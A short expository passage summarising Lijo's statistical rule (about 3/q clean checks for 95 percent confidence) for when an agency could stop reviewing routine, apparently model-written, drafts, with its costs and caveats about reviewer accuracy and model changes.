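Lijo gives a standard statistical rule for when an agency could stop reviewing routine drafts altogether. To be 95 percent confident that no more than a share q of drafts contain a serious error, an office has to check about 3/q drafts and find no serious errors. For a limit of 1 percent, that means 300 clean drafts, which would take nine people a month to check at 3 hours each. Those checks would have to be much better than ordinary review, because a reviewer who misses 40 percent of visible errors will pass many drafts that aren't clean. The agency would need six months to accumulate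 300 high-stakes memos, and it would have to restart the count if it changed models.
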